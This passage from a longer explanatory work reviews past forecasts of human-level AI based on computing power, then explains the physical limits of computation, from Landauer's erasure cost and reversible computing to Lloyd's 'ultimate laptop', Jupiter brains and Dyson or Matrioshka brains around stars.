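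When such chips first went on sale, no program could use one to do everything a person can. Moravec had allowed for some delay and, in *Rise of the Robots*, expected robots with this much computing power to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

Sandberg and Bostrom predicted when a million dollars would buy enough computing to simulate the brain at each level of detail, using one trend from supercomputers and a slower one from ordinary computers. The slower trend gave 2023 for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which proved too cautious, since that much 16-bit computing cost only about $100,000 by 2020. The supercomputer trend was too optimistic about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. It gave 2019, when a million dollars bought only about a hundredth of that.

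The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a higher figure for the brain, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and predicted in 2001 that $1,000 would buy that much computing power in about 2023. He was too optimistic by a factor of at least 100. His better-known forecast of human-level AI by 2029, which relied on this hardware calculation, could still come true, and many AI researchers now take such dates seriously. If it does, it will be because the software needed less computing power than he assumed or because companies spent far more than $1,000 on each machine.

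Kurzweil's argument about exponential growth influenced Shane Legg. From about 2009, Legg gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI and 2028 as the average of his probability distribution. 2025 has passed without a system that most people would call fully human-level, but 2028 looks far more plausible than it did when he chose it.

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, tried to correct the main weakness of the older forecasts by also estimating how much computing training would take. Her 2020 report drew on Carlsmith's work on the brain and considered several possible amounts. The smallest was the computing a brain does while a person grows up, about 10²⁴ FLOP, and the largest was all the computing done by nervous systems during evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. All the AI chips of July 2026 together would need 23 seconds for the first and about 70 billion years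 for the second, so her forecast depended heavily on how much weight she gave each possibility.

Cotra first put her median for AI that transforms the world at about 2050, then moved it to about 2040 in 2022. The AI Futures Project now expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. If that happens and the wider transformation soon follows, Cotra's forecast, the most careful of these, will have been more than ten years too late, and Legg's much simpler one will have been nearly right.

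## Physical limits on what matter can compute

Computronium is hypothetical matter arranged to compute as well as physics allows. An AI that kept improving its own hardware would eventually run out of better designs, and its computers would then be made of something like computronium. Physicists can estimate how powerful such matter would be without knowing how to build it, because energy, heat, gravity and the speed of light constrain every computer. By their highest estimate, one kilogram would be about 30 orders of magnitude more powerful than an H100 chip.

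### From imitation to performance

The word "computronium" goes back to Norman Margolus and Tommaso Toffoli at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They built machines for running cellular automata, which are grids of cells that repeatedly update by the same simple rule, each according to the state of its neighbours. With the right rule, a grid can imitate something else, such as a flowing liquid. People usually date "computronium" to 1991, but *Computronium* (Science News, February 1990) had already called it "the 'element' that imitates". According to Chen, Margolus and Toffoli coined the related term "programmable matter" in 1991 to describe one of their machines, the CAM-8.

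In *Crystalline Computation*, Margolus (1998) expected the most powerful general-purpose computers of the distant future to be crystals of identical computing elements. Identical parts are easier to design, build and test, and the program could supply any irregularity a task required. He thought a small chunk of "computeronium", as he spelled it, would outperform all the computers then in the world combined.

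Later writers use "computronium" to describe performance more than imitation. Gildert's *Why “Computronium” is really “Unobtanium”* gives a common definition, a material in which every atom does useful computing and as little energy as possible is wasted as heat. Masi's *A Bound on Equipartition of Energy* (2011) attributes a stricter sense to Margolus, in which computronium is a medium that computes as fast as quantum mechanics permits for its energy.

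There may be no single best material. Bradbury (2002), in *Computronium*, argued that computronium would always be partly specialised, because the best hardware for one problem is rarely the best for another. Its owner would have to choose between using whatever hardware was available and spending time and energy on rebuilding it. The ideal design might also need rare elements. (Bradbury believed that someone had invented the word in 1999, nine years after Science News printed it.)

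### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that every logical operation must give off a minimum amount of heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that this is true only of operations that destroy information.

His reasoning starts from the fact that the basic laws of physics never turn two different situations into the same one. Erasing a bit seems to do exactly that, because the bit ends up as 0 whether it started as 0 or 1. The difference must therefore survive somewhere else. If it passes into another bit of the computer, the computer has only moved the information. If it passes into the random motion of nearby molecules, it becomes heat. The least heat that erasing one bit can produce is

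k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature, this Landauer limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At that price, the brain's 20 watts would pay for the 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second that Carlsmith calculated, or about seven million for each floating-point operation in his central estimate.

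Computer chips are much further from the Landauer limit than living cells are. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) estimates that a modern transistor uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per irreversible operation, or 35,000 times the limit. Making or breaking a strong chemical bond takes about 56 times the limit, and the hydrogen bonds that hold the two strands of DNA together take about a tenth as much energy as a strong bond.

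Conventional chips can therefore become at most about 35,000 times more energy-efficient. An H100 improved by that factor would perform 3.5 × 10¹⁹ floating-point operations per second on the same power. The actual limit is lower, because the random motion of atoms would often flip a switch that used so little energy.

The limit falls as the temperature falls, so the minimum energy needed to erase a bit at 3 kelvin is a hundredth of that at room temperature. But a refrigerator in a warm room uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves, so a lower temperature reduces total energy use only if the computer's surroundings are already cold.

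### Computing without erasing

Some operations lose no information. A NOT gate, for example, turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so you can always work out its input from its output. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, and the information about which pair it was is lost.

Toffoli invented a gate that avoids this loss. It takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the first two. The first two bits don't change, so applying the gate again restores the original input. Combinations of Toffoli gates can carry out any digital computation.

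A reversible program, however, fills its memory with intermediate results. In 1973 Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett published a way to clear them without erasing anything. The computer runs the program forwards, copies the answer, and then runs the program backwards, which returns every other bit to its starting value. This roughly doubles the number of steps. Doing it in stages can save memory but takes even more steps. Yves Lecerf had published a reversible design ten years before Bennett, but Reilly and Lloyd found only one citation of it between 1963 and 1992.

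Bennett and Landauer concluded in *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation* (Scientific American, 1985) that there seems to be no minimum energy for a logical step. Engineers have since built reversible circuits that waste considerably less energy than ordinary ones, though the savings are generally largest when the circuits run slowly.

Reversibility matters most for a solid block of computing elements. Doubling the width of a cube gives it eight times as many elements but only four times as much surface through which to lose heat, so a large block of ordinary chips would overheat. Margolus wanted his crystals to use reversible elements for this reason.

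Even a reversible computer can't avoid the Landauer limit entirely, because stray disturbances sometimes flip a bit. The computer can detect and correct the mistake, but it then holds a record of what went wrong. It must either erase that record, which produces heat, or keep it, which uses up memory. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, Reilly and Lloyd calculate that a step produces about

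ε × log₂(1/ε) bits

of unwanted information. With one error in a million steps, this comes to 2 × 10⁻⁵ bits per step, or one bit erasure for every 50,000 operations. Twenty watts could then pay for 3.5 × 10²⁶ reversible operations a second, assuming that nothing else in the machine wasted energy. However rare the errors are, a computation that runs twice as long needs twice as much energy or blank memory to deal with them.

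### How fast matter can change

A computer that wastes no energy still needs energy to run quickly. In 1998 Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved a limit on how soon a physical system can reach a new state that a measurement could reliably tell apart from the old one:

t ≥ h / 4E

Here h is Planck's constant (6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) and E is the system's average energy above the lowest it can have.

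A quantum system can be in a combination of several energies at once. Each part of the combination behaves like a clock hand that turns at a speed proportional to its energy. The system becomes fully distinguishable from its starting state when the hands cancel out. In the simplest case, half of the combination has no energy and the other half has 2E, so the average is E. The first hand stands still, while the second goes round once every h/2E seconds. After half a turn, the two hands point in opposite directions and cancel. This takes h/4E seconds, which equals the limit.

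The proof for all other combinations is short. Let S be the overlap between the starting state and the state at time t. S is a complex number that equals 1 at the start and 0 once the two states are fully distinguishable. Margolus and Levitin use the fact that cos x is never less than 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x) when x is zero or more, which gives

real part of S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) × imaginary part of S

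When S is 0, both its parts are 0. That leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t must be at least h/4E.

One joule therefore allows at most 6 × 10³³ changes a second if the system flips back and forth between two states. If it moves through a long series of new states, the maximum is half that. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't raise the total rate, because each processor has less energy and runs more slowly.

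Hans Bremermann, a mathematician, had proposed a similar limit in 1962. A mass m contains the energy mc², where c is the speed of light, and Bremermann's limit is

mc² / h ≈ 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for one kilogram

Bremermann combined the speed of light and the uncertainty principle with Claude Shannon's theory of communication over noisy channels. Deffner and Campbell (2017) call the argument "almost heuristic" in *Quantum speed limits*. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein objected that Bremermann had confused the energy of noise in a channel with the uncertainty in a system's energy. Margolus and Levitin's formula gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ changes a second for a kilogram of matter, exactly four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing an energy by Planck's constant is the obvious way to get a rate, and most derivations will end up near that answer, so the close agreement doesn't show that Bremermann's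 argument was sound.

### How much matter can store

A memory of n bits can be in 2ⁿ different states. In reverse, any object that can be in W distinguishable states can store log₂ W bits. Physicists already had a measure of W in entropy, which equals k × ln W when every state is equally likely. The most an object can store is therefore

maximum entropy / (k × ln 2) bits

Bekenstein found an upper limit that requires only the object's size and energy. An object with energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can store at most

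2πRE / (ħc × ln 2) bits

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this comes to 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. His argument was that dropping an object with more entropy than this into a black hole could reduce the total entropy of the universe, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Black holes themselves reach the Bekenstein bound exactly, but everything familiar falls far below it.

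### The ultimate laptop

In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied these limits to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. He called it the "ultimate laptop". It devotes all of its energy, including the energy locked up in its mass, to computing:

E = mc² ≈ 9 × 10¹⁶ joules

4E / h ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second

Each of these operations flips a single bit. Even if a floating-point operation took 10,000 flips, the laptop would match about 5 × 10³¹ human brains at Carlsmith's central estimate.

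To use all that energy, the laptop has to turn its matter into radiation. Lloyd estimated its memory by imagining a one-litre box full of light. Light with this much energy has a temperature of about 600 million kelvin, roughly 40 times that of the centre of the Sun. Lloyd says the working laptop would look like a thermonuclear explosion or "a little piece of the Big Bang". The entropy of light is 4E/3T, where E is its energy and T its temperature. This comes to 2 × 10⁸ joules per kelvin, so the laptop can store about 2 × 10³¹ bits. Lloyd left out other kinds of particle, but 10,000 times as many kinds would increase the memory only tenfold.

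Each bit would flip about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ times a second. Light takes about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds to cross the ten-centimetre laptop, and in that time each bit would flip roughly 10¹⁰ times. Because each part would perform billions of steps before a signal could arrive from the other side, the laptop would be extremely parallel and badly suited to a calculation in which each step depends on a result from far away.

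Correcting errors would be a serious problem. Lloyd assumed that the laptop radiates its errors from its surface at the temperature of its memory. It could remove about 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits a second this way, so it could tolerate only about one error in every 10 billion operations. At that error rate, it would take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's entire output, and would use the energy equivalent of its own mass in less than a nanosecond. Lloyd concludes that the laptop would need to run below its maximum speed.

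He also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter, which contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. Existing quantum computers already store a bit on a single nucleus or atom. The forces between electrons and nuclei involve energies of around an electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), which is enough for about 10¹⁵ flips a second:

10²⁵ bits × 10¹⁵ flips per second = 10⁴⁰ operations per second

This is more than ten orders of magnitude slower than the ultimate laptop, but it doesn't require anyone to contain an explosion.

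### A computer compressed into a black hole

Signals take less time to cross a smaller computer. Lloyd considered the extreme case, in which the kilogram is compressed into a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, more than 500 billion times smaller than a proton. Its energy is the same, so it still performs 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, but its memory shrinks to 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, about as much as a few hundred hard drives hold.

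Because so few bits share so much energy, each one flips in about 7 × 10⁻³⁵ seconds. A signal travels around the hole in about a quarter of that time, so every bit can communicate with every other bit in the time it takes to flip. Computation has become serial, meaning that the whole machine can work on one step and use the result in the next.

Black holes lose energy as Hawking radiation, and smaller ones lose it faster. Lloyd estimated that a one-kilogram black hole would last about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds and perform at most 10³² operations before it disappeared. It would release as much energy as a 21-megaton bomb. The ordinary-matter computer would perform as many operations in ten billionths of a second without releasing that energy.

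Using a black hole as a computer would mean encoding the program in the matter that forms it and reading the answer from its radiation. This could work only if black holes preserve information, which physicists long doubted but now mostly accept. Reilly and Lloyd calculate that exactly half of a black hole's energy is available for computing and the other half is heat. They also find that the plan is probably unworkable, partly because the hole has no way to discard its errors. A hole of mass M performs roughly (M/m)⁴ operations in its lifetime but can store only about (M/m)² bits, where m is the Planck mass, 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ kilograms. To keep errors from filling its memory, a one-kilogram hole could make no more than about one error in 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. A hole that lasted 80 years would weigh about 300,000 tonnes and could make no more than one in 2 × 10³².

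Reading the answer may be just as hard. For the first half of the black hole's life, its radiation looks completely random. After that, the answer is hidden in subtle correlations between the new radiation and everything the hole has already emitted. Some physicists suspect that extracting it is as hard as breaking a strong code.

### More steps than changes of state

Lloyd's figure for speed assumes that each logical step puts the computer into a fully distinguishable new state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, proved that this is not always necessary. A computer can complete many logical steps before its state is fully distinguishable from the one it started in, much as a kilometre-long train passes many telegraph poles before it clears its starting position. Margolus and Levitin limit how soon the computer can reach a fully distinguishable state,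 which corresponds to the train travelling its own length, while Jordan's logical steps correspond to passing the poles.

His design includes a counter that records which step the computation has reached. A quantum counter can hold many step numbers at once, each paired with the data as they stand at that step. For a program of 1,000 steps, the method works roughly like this:

1. Add 1,000 idle steps before the program and 1,000 after it.
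2. Start with the counter spread across all the early idle steps, where the data are still unchanged.
3. Let the spread-out state move along the counter, as a wave would, until it covers only the idle steps at the end.
4. Measure the counter. Whichever number comes up, the program has finished and the data contain the answer.

The computer passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, whether it performs 1,000 useful steps or a million. A long enough program can therefore exceed the supposed energy limit on steps per second by any factor. In one version, the wave spreads as it travels, and the computer finishes with a probability of at least 88%. Jordan also gives a version in which the wave keeps its shape. The exact time of each step is very uncertain, but the steps always happen in the right order.

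The proof doesn't mean that computers could be infinitely fast. In Jordan's designs, making the speed grow without limit at a fixed energy would require ever stronger forces between the parts. If the forces keep a fixed strength, a longer program needs less energy to run at the same speed, but it doesn't run faster. Jordan leaves open whether limiting the forces would be enough to restore a speed limit in general, and whether a computer of this kind could cope with noise.

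A limit does return if there is a maximum density of bits and a maximum signal speed, because neighbouring bits can't affect each other sooner than a signal can travel between them. With d bits per cubic metre and a signal speed of v, each step takes at least about

1 / (d^(1/3) × v) seconds

In the ordinary-matter computer, the nuclei are about half a nanometre apart. Light crosses that gap in 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds, which limits the kilogram to about 10⁴³ operations a second, a thousand times Lloyd's figure. The bits of the ultimate laptop are much closer together, and the same calculation gives about 2 × 10⁵¹, only three or four times his figure. So although Jordan has shown that Lloyd's argument was incomplete, a rough limit based on the laptop's density and the speed of light is close to Lloyd's. The calculation is less reliable for black holes, where it may be unclear what it means for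 two bits to be neighbours.

### Imperfect clocks

Gravity may impose stricter limits. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* (Gambini, Porto and Pullin, 2005) begins with the fact that an accurate clock has to be heavy, but a clock with too much mass in too small a space collapses into a black hole. Some physicists have concluded from this that even the best possible clock would be off by about 10⁻²⁹ seconds after running for one second.

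A quantum computer has to carry out each operation for exactly the right length of time, so an imperfect clock causes errors. The computer can remove these errors no faster than light can carry them away. The errors grow with the square of the energy in each operation, so they are worst for a serial computer, which concentrates its energy in a few very fast operations.

| One kilogram of | Memory, in bits | Lloyd's limit, operations per second | With imperfect clocks |
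|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter | 10²⁵ | 10⁴⁰ | 10⁴⁰ in parallel, 10³⁹ in series |
| Ultimate laptop | 2 × 10³¹ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 10⁴⁷ in parallel, 10⁴² in series |
| Black hole | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 10⁴⁷ |

The ordinary-matter computer is hardly affected because its operations use so little energy. The other reductions rest on ideas about quantum gravity that nobody has been able to test, so they are much less secure than Margolus and Levitin's theorem.

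### From a limit to a working machine

Lloyd warns that there is no guarantee anyone will ever reach these limits, which apply to every change of state, useful or not. He estimates that two heavy atomic nuclei colliding in a particle accelerator perform about 10,000 operations on 10,000 bits. But the collision computes only its own result, so it couldn't be used for word processing. A useful machine also has to accept a program, keep out disturbances and deliver an answer.

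Some small quantum computers already flip bits as fast as Margolus and Levitin's theorem allows for the energy they use. They are far slower than the ultimate laptop because almost all of their energy remains in the mass of their atoms, and because their designers keep energies low to control the machines precisely. Reading out the answer can also be slow. At 10¹² bits a second, reading 10²³ bits one after another would take more than 3,000 years. In 2000 Lloyd calculated that computers would take about 250 years to match the ultimate laptop if they kept improving at their historical rate, which he thought highly unlikely.

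Reilly and Lloyd apply the same physics to AI. They estimate that training a language model takes about 100,000 times as much power as a brain uses, and suggest that artificial general intelligence will require new kinds of hardware instead of larger versions of today's. The difference in efficiency shows that better hardware is possible, but not that general intelligence requires it, because an inefficient machine can still be intelligent if its owner can pay for the electricity.

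Heat is likely to become a problem for a computer made of ordinary matter long before the speed limit does. If a kilogram erased a bit with each of its 10⁴⁰ operations a second at room temperature, it would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, about 170 times the power of the sunlight reaching the Earth. If only one kilowatt of heat can be removed, about the output of a small electric heater, the Landauer limit allows 3.5 × 10²³ bit erasures a second, and the number of operations depends on how rarely the machine makes a mistake.

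| Type of computer | Most operations per second on one kilowatt |
|---|---|
| Erases a bit at every step | 3.5 × 10²³ |
| Reversible, one error in a thousand steps | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Reversible, one error in a million | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Reversible, one error in 10¹² | 9 × 10³³ |
| Reversible, one error in 10¹⁸ | 6 × 10³⁹ |

These figures assume that correcting errors is the only thing that produces heat. Only the last machine comes close to Lloyd's 10⁴⁰.

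## Computers the size of planets and stars

A larger computer can perform more operations, but it has less surface area per kilogram to shed heat, and signals take longer to cross it. In the 1990s, members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped technology would remove human limits, discussed two designs that handle this trade-off in opposite ways. A Jupiter brain packs its parts into a single planet-sized body so that they can exchange signals quickly. A Matrioshka brain surrounds a star and uses all of its light, which gives it far more energy to compute with, but a message takes minutes or even days to cross it.

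### A brain as large as a planet

The name "Jupiter brain" probably came from Perry Metzger, who wrote for the list. Sandberg (1999), in *Re: Meme trace*, thought the idea came from Keith Henson, who had talked about turning Jupiter into hardware for running copies of himself.

In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999), Sandberg sketched a Jupiter brain called Zeus. It is much smaller than Jupiter, a ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. A shield around it blocks radiation and holds the radiators, and fusion reactors outside the shield supply the power. The ball contains reversible circuits and molecular memory, but links between processors fill more than 99.9% of it. Only 1% of those links are long.

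Gravity limits the size of such a ball. The pressure at its centre grows with the square of its radius. In solid diamond, that pressure would break the chemical bonds once the radius passed about 9,760 kilometres. A structure half as dense could have twice the radius and four times the mass, but signals would take twice as long to cross it.

Heat is a stricter limit. In a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg calculated the largest ball that can cool itself just by glowing:

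R = 3σT⁴ / P

Here P is the heat produced in each cubic metre, T is the highest temperature the material can stand, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Ordinary solids melt by about 3,600 kelvin, which gives these maximum sizes:

| Material | Heat per cubic metre | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional processors | 100 million watts | 29 cm |
| Quantum-dot circuits at full speed | 62,000 watts | 470 m |
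| Anything that produces as much heat as brain tissue | 14,300 watts | 2 km |
| Quantum-dot circuits at 3% of full speed | 62 watts | 470 km |
| A computer the size of Zeus | 3 watts | 9,000 km |

The quantum-dot rows show that running more slowly can increase the total amount of computation. These circuits are nearly reversible, so at 3% of full speed they produce a thousandth of the heat. The ball can then have a thousand times the radius, and so a billion times the volume, and perform about 30 million times as many operations a second. Pumping coolant through the ball also helps, but the pipes take up space and lengthen the signal paths. Sandberg's post concludes that asteroid-sized computers would be far easier to build than planet-sized ones, which would have to use reversible computing or consist mostly of memory.

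Heat played a smaller part in earlier estimates. *RE: Jupiter brain substrate*, a message of May 1999, considered a Jupiter brain 100,000 kilometres across with a tenth of its mass devoted to molecular computers. It estimated that the machine would carry out about 10⁴⁹ instructions a second. If each instruction erased one bit at room temperature, the machine would give off 75 times as much heat as the Sun. Bostrom later used a figure ten million times lower, 10⁴² operations a second, for a computer with the mass of a large planet.

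### Dyson spheres and the Kardashev scale

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a growing civilisation might eventually surround its star and use all of its light. He credited the idea to Olaf Stapledon's 1937 novel *Star Maker*. Dyson meant a "loose collection or swarm of objects", each in its own orbit, although people often imagine a Dyson sphere as a solid shell.

The astronomer Jason Wright (2020) explains that a rigid shell around a star would buckle and would not stay centred. The star's pulls on the different parts of a perfectly round shell cancel out wherever the star is inside it, so a small push would eventually make the shell drift into the star.

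Kardashev's energy scale for civilisations followed four years after Dyson's proposal and has three types. A Type I civilisation has roughly the power of a planet at its disposal, a Type II civilisation uses its star's entire output, and a Type III civilisation does the same with a galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan later filled in the gaps between the types. On his version of the scale, a civilisation that uses P watts has the rating

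K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which rates 0.73 on the Kardashev scale. A civilisation that used all of the Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts would rate 2.06. The scale doesn't measure what the power achieves. A civilisation whose computers ran at the Landauer limit could compute 35,000 times as much as one with the same rating that used today's transistors.

### Why Bradbury nested the shells

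By July 1999 Bradbury considered Jupiter brains "an obsolete concept". In *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, Bradbury (1999) argued that a planet-sized body could not use a star's whole output without melting, and would waste much of its energy pumping coolant against friction. He proposed a set of nested Dyson spheres instead. He called it a Matrioshka brain, after the Russian dolls, because he thought an idea needed "a cool name" to become popular.

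The innermost shell absorbs the starlight, computes with it and radiates the energy outwards as heat. The next shell is further out and cooler, so it can run on that heat, and it passes its own waste heat to the shell beyond. Bradbury expected each layer to use whichever kind of computronium worked best at its temperature, so the whole machine could use most of the elements in a solar system. Messages would mostly travel inwards, where the distances are shorter.

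Bradbury estimated that a single shell might use about 30% of a star's energy, and a nested set 80–90%. He put the machine's capacity for thought at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ times that of the human population. With six billion people in 1999 and Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) for each brain, that is 6 × 10³⁹ to 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP/s. Two weeks later, Bradbury described the design in more detail in *Matrioshka Brains* (1999).

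*Matrioshka Brain* (Eddison, Marsden and colleagues, 2017) estimates that the machine would be 9 × 10¹⁸ times as fast as the fastest supercomputer of 2017, or about 10³⁶ FLOP/s. The Sun could power 5 × 10²³ of the more efficient H100 chips, at about 700 watts each, and together they would perform 5 × 10³⁸ FLOP/s. Bradbury's estimate therefore requires hardware only about 10 to 100 times as efficient as this 2022 chip, while the Landauer limit would allow hardware 35,000 times as efficient.

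### What the Sun's output could pay for

The simplest estimate for a star-powered computer divides the Sun's power by the least energy needed to erase a bit at room temperature:

(3.8 × 10²⁶) / (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bit erasures per second

If H100s were 35,000 times more efficient, they would perform about 2 × 10⁴³ FLOP/s on the same power. By Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, that would match more than two billion billion brains for every person now alive.

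A sphere around the Sun that radiates the Sun's whole output from its outer surface would be at room temperature if its radius were 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, a little beyond the orbit of Mars. At the Earth's distance, it would be at about 390 kelvin, hotter than boiling water.

A larger sphere is colder, so each erasure takes less energy. But the heat that each square metre of surface radiates falls with the fourth power of its temperature. A sphere at half the temperature therefore needs 16 times the area to radiate the same heat, and 16 times the material if its thickness stays the same.

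| Temperature of the sphere | Distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Bit erasures per second | Material needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 1.7 | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 1 |
| 150 K | 7 | 2.6 × 10⁴⁷ | 16 |
| 75 K | 28 | 5.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 256 |
| 30 K | 172 | 1.3 × 10⁴⁸ | 10,000 |

Wright calculates that Jupiter's mass would make a spherical shell a few metres thick around the Sun at the Earth's distance. A shell at 30 kelvin would have to be larger, so the same mass would make it only about a fifth of a millimetre thick. Light from other stars and the afterglow of the Big Bang would keep the shell from cooling below about 4 kelvin, where it could erase about 10⁴⁹ bits a second.

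In 1999, Sandberg looked for the best size and found a sphere at 6 kelvin, so large that sunlight would take 26 days to reach it. He gave its capacity as 1.2 × 10⁵⁰ erasures a second, though his formulas yield only about 3.5 × 10⁴⁸. He thought the sphere was far too large to be practical.

### Why extra shells add nothing

Bradbury nested the shells because a single shell wastes heat that another could use. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, checks whether reusing this heat allows more computation. He tracks entropy, which heat carries and which every erased bit increases.

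1. A sphere can't store a star's output for long. In under a thousand years the Sun produces enough energy to blow Jupiter apart and throw every atom of it out of the solar system. A lasting sphere must therefore radiate as much energy as it receives, and for a given star its temperature depends only on its size.
2. Sunlight comes from a surface at nearly 5,800 kelvin, so it carries little entropy for its energy. The sphere radiates the same energy at a much lower temperature, and this radiation carries far more entropy.
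3. The difference between the entropy going out and the entropy coming in sets the number of bits the sphere can erase.

If L is the star's power, T\* its surface temperature and T the temperature of the sphere, the most erasures per second are

(4/3) × L / (k × ln 2) × (1/T − 1/T\*)

The factor of 4/3 is there because thermal radiation carries a third more entropy than the same amount of heat flowing between two solid objects. For a sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun, the formula gives 1.3 × 10⁴⁷.

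Now add an inner shell at temperature T₁. The inner shell's share depends on 1/T₁ − 1/T\* and the outer shell's on 1/T − 1/T₁. When you add the two, T₁ cancels:

(1/T₁ − 1/T\*) + (1/T − 1/T₁) = 1/T − 1/T\*

An inner shell at 1,000 kelvin could perform 4.4 × 10⁴⁶ erasures a second, but it would leave only 8.2 × 10⁴⁶ for the outer shell, so the total would be the same as before. Similarly, a turbine halfway down a waterfall and another at the bottom can't together produce more power than one at the bottom, because the water still falls the same distance.

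This calculation assumes perfect engines, which would have to run extremely slowly. For engines that deliver as much power as possible, engineers often use a lower limit, called the endoreversible limit. With such engines, the inner shell would reduce the total by about 18%, because energy is lost at each stage. Wright concludes that Matrioshka brains are not the best way to arrange a computer around a star. An ideal single sphere at the Earth's distance could already turn about 95% of the sunlight into useful work, so Bradbury's 30% must reflect the limits of real equipment.

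Nesting does help if the computers are far less efficient than the Landauer limit and use the same energy for each operation whatever their temperature. Cooling such a computer doesn't reduce the energy it needs, but the next shell can still run on its waste heat. Wright's example has five shells, at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 kelvin. Each uses most of the energy that reaches it and passes all of it on as heat, so together they can do 3.6 times as much work as using the star's output once would allow. The three warmest shells account for 2.2 of that, and the coldest would be about 1,550 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. Today's chips are inefficient enough to benefit, but Bradbury's design loses its advantage as hardware approaches the limits of physics.

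### Larger spheres or smaller ones

Wright also considers where to put a limited amount of material. If you move a small computer from the Earth's distance to a tenth of that distance, it receives 100 times as much sunlight. It also heats up from 390 to about 1,250 kelvin, so each erasure takes about three times as much energy. Overall, it can perform about 27 times as many erasures.

By Wright's formula, the best place for a small computer is only 1.8 solar radii from the Sun's centre. The temperature there would be about 4,300 kelvin, which would melt almost any material, so in practice the computer can go only as close as its melting point allows. Builders with more material would add computers at that distance until they blocked most of the light, and only then move outwards. After that, doubling the material raises the computing rate by only about 19%. Wright therefore expects Dyson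 spheres to be small and hot.

In 2020, Wright had been more optimistic about large spheres. He compared a sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun with the coldest one possible and found that it achieved only about 1% of the maximum rate of computation. He suggested that there might be "great profit" in building larger spheres for computing, though he already knew that doubling the rate took 16 times the material.

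The later paper keeps this relationship. It corrects the earlier one by adding a factor of 4/3, but this raises the estimate by a third for spheres of every size, so it can't favour small ones. Wright changed the comparison, from how far a sphere falls short of the maximum in 2020 to how much each additional tonne contributes in 2023. A civilisation with unlimited material should still build the large, cold sphere, but one that has to dismantle planets for material would probably stop much earlier or start on another star.

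The same formula also limits how many errors a reversible computer could erase each second.

### One mind or a society

Light takes about half a second to cross a body the size of Jupiter and about 17 minutes to cross a sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun. To compare such delays with the speed of a system's parts, Sandberg divides the time a signal needs to cross the system by the time its parts need for one step. A nerve signal crosses the brain in about a thousandth of a second, and a neuron takes about as long for one step, so the ratio for a brain is about 1. For a planet-sized computer to have the same ratio, its parts would have to run at only about 25 steps a second.

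Nobody would build such a computer and then run it that slowly. Suppose instead that its parts take a nanosecond for each step, or that they run human-like minds at a million times normal speed:

| Machine | Light crosses it in | Steps in that time | Wait for a mind a million times faster than ours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus | 0.06 seconds | 60 million | 17 hours |
| Jupiter-sized brain | 0.5 seconds | 500 million | 5½ days |
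| Sphere at the Earth's distance | 17 minutes | 10¹² | 32 years |
| Sphere at 30 K | 2 days | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 5,400 years |

Two minds that had to wait 32 years for each other's messages would be more like two countries that occasionally exchanged letters than parts of one person.

One way to keep the machine unified is to have it think slowly. The human mind acts as a whole over a few tenths of a second, and Sandberg calculates that a human-like mind running at normal speed could be up to 30,000 kilometres across. By the same standard, a mind as wide as Jupiter would have to think about five times more slowly than a person. One that filled a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit would think 10,000 times more slowly than a person, taking nearly three hours over a thought that takes us a second.

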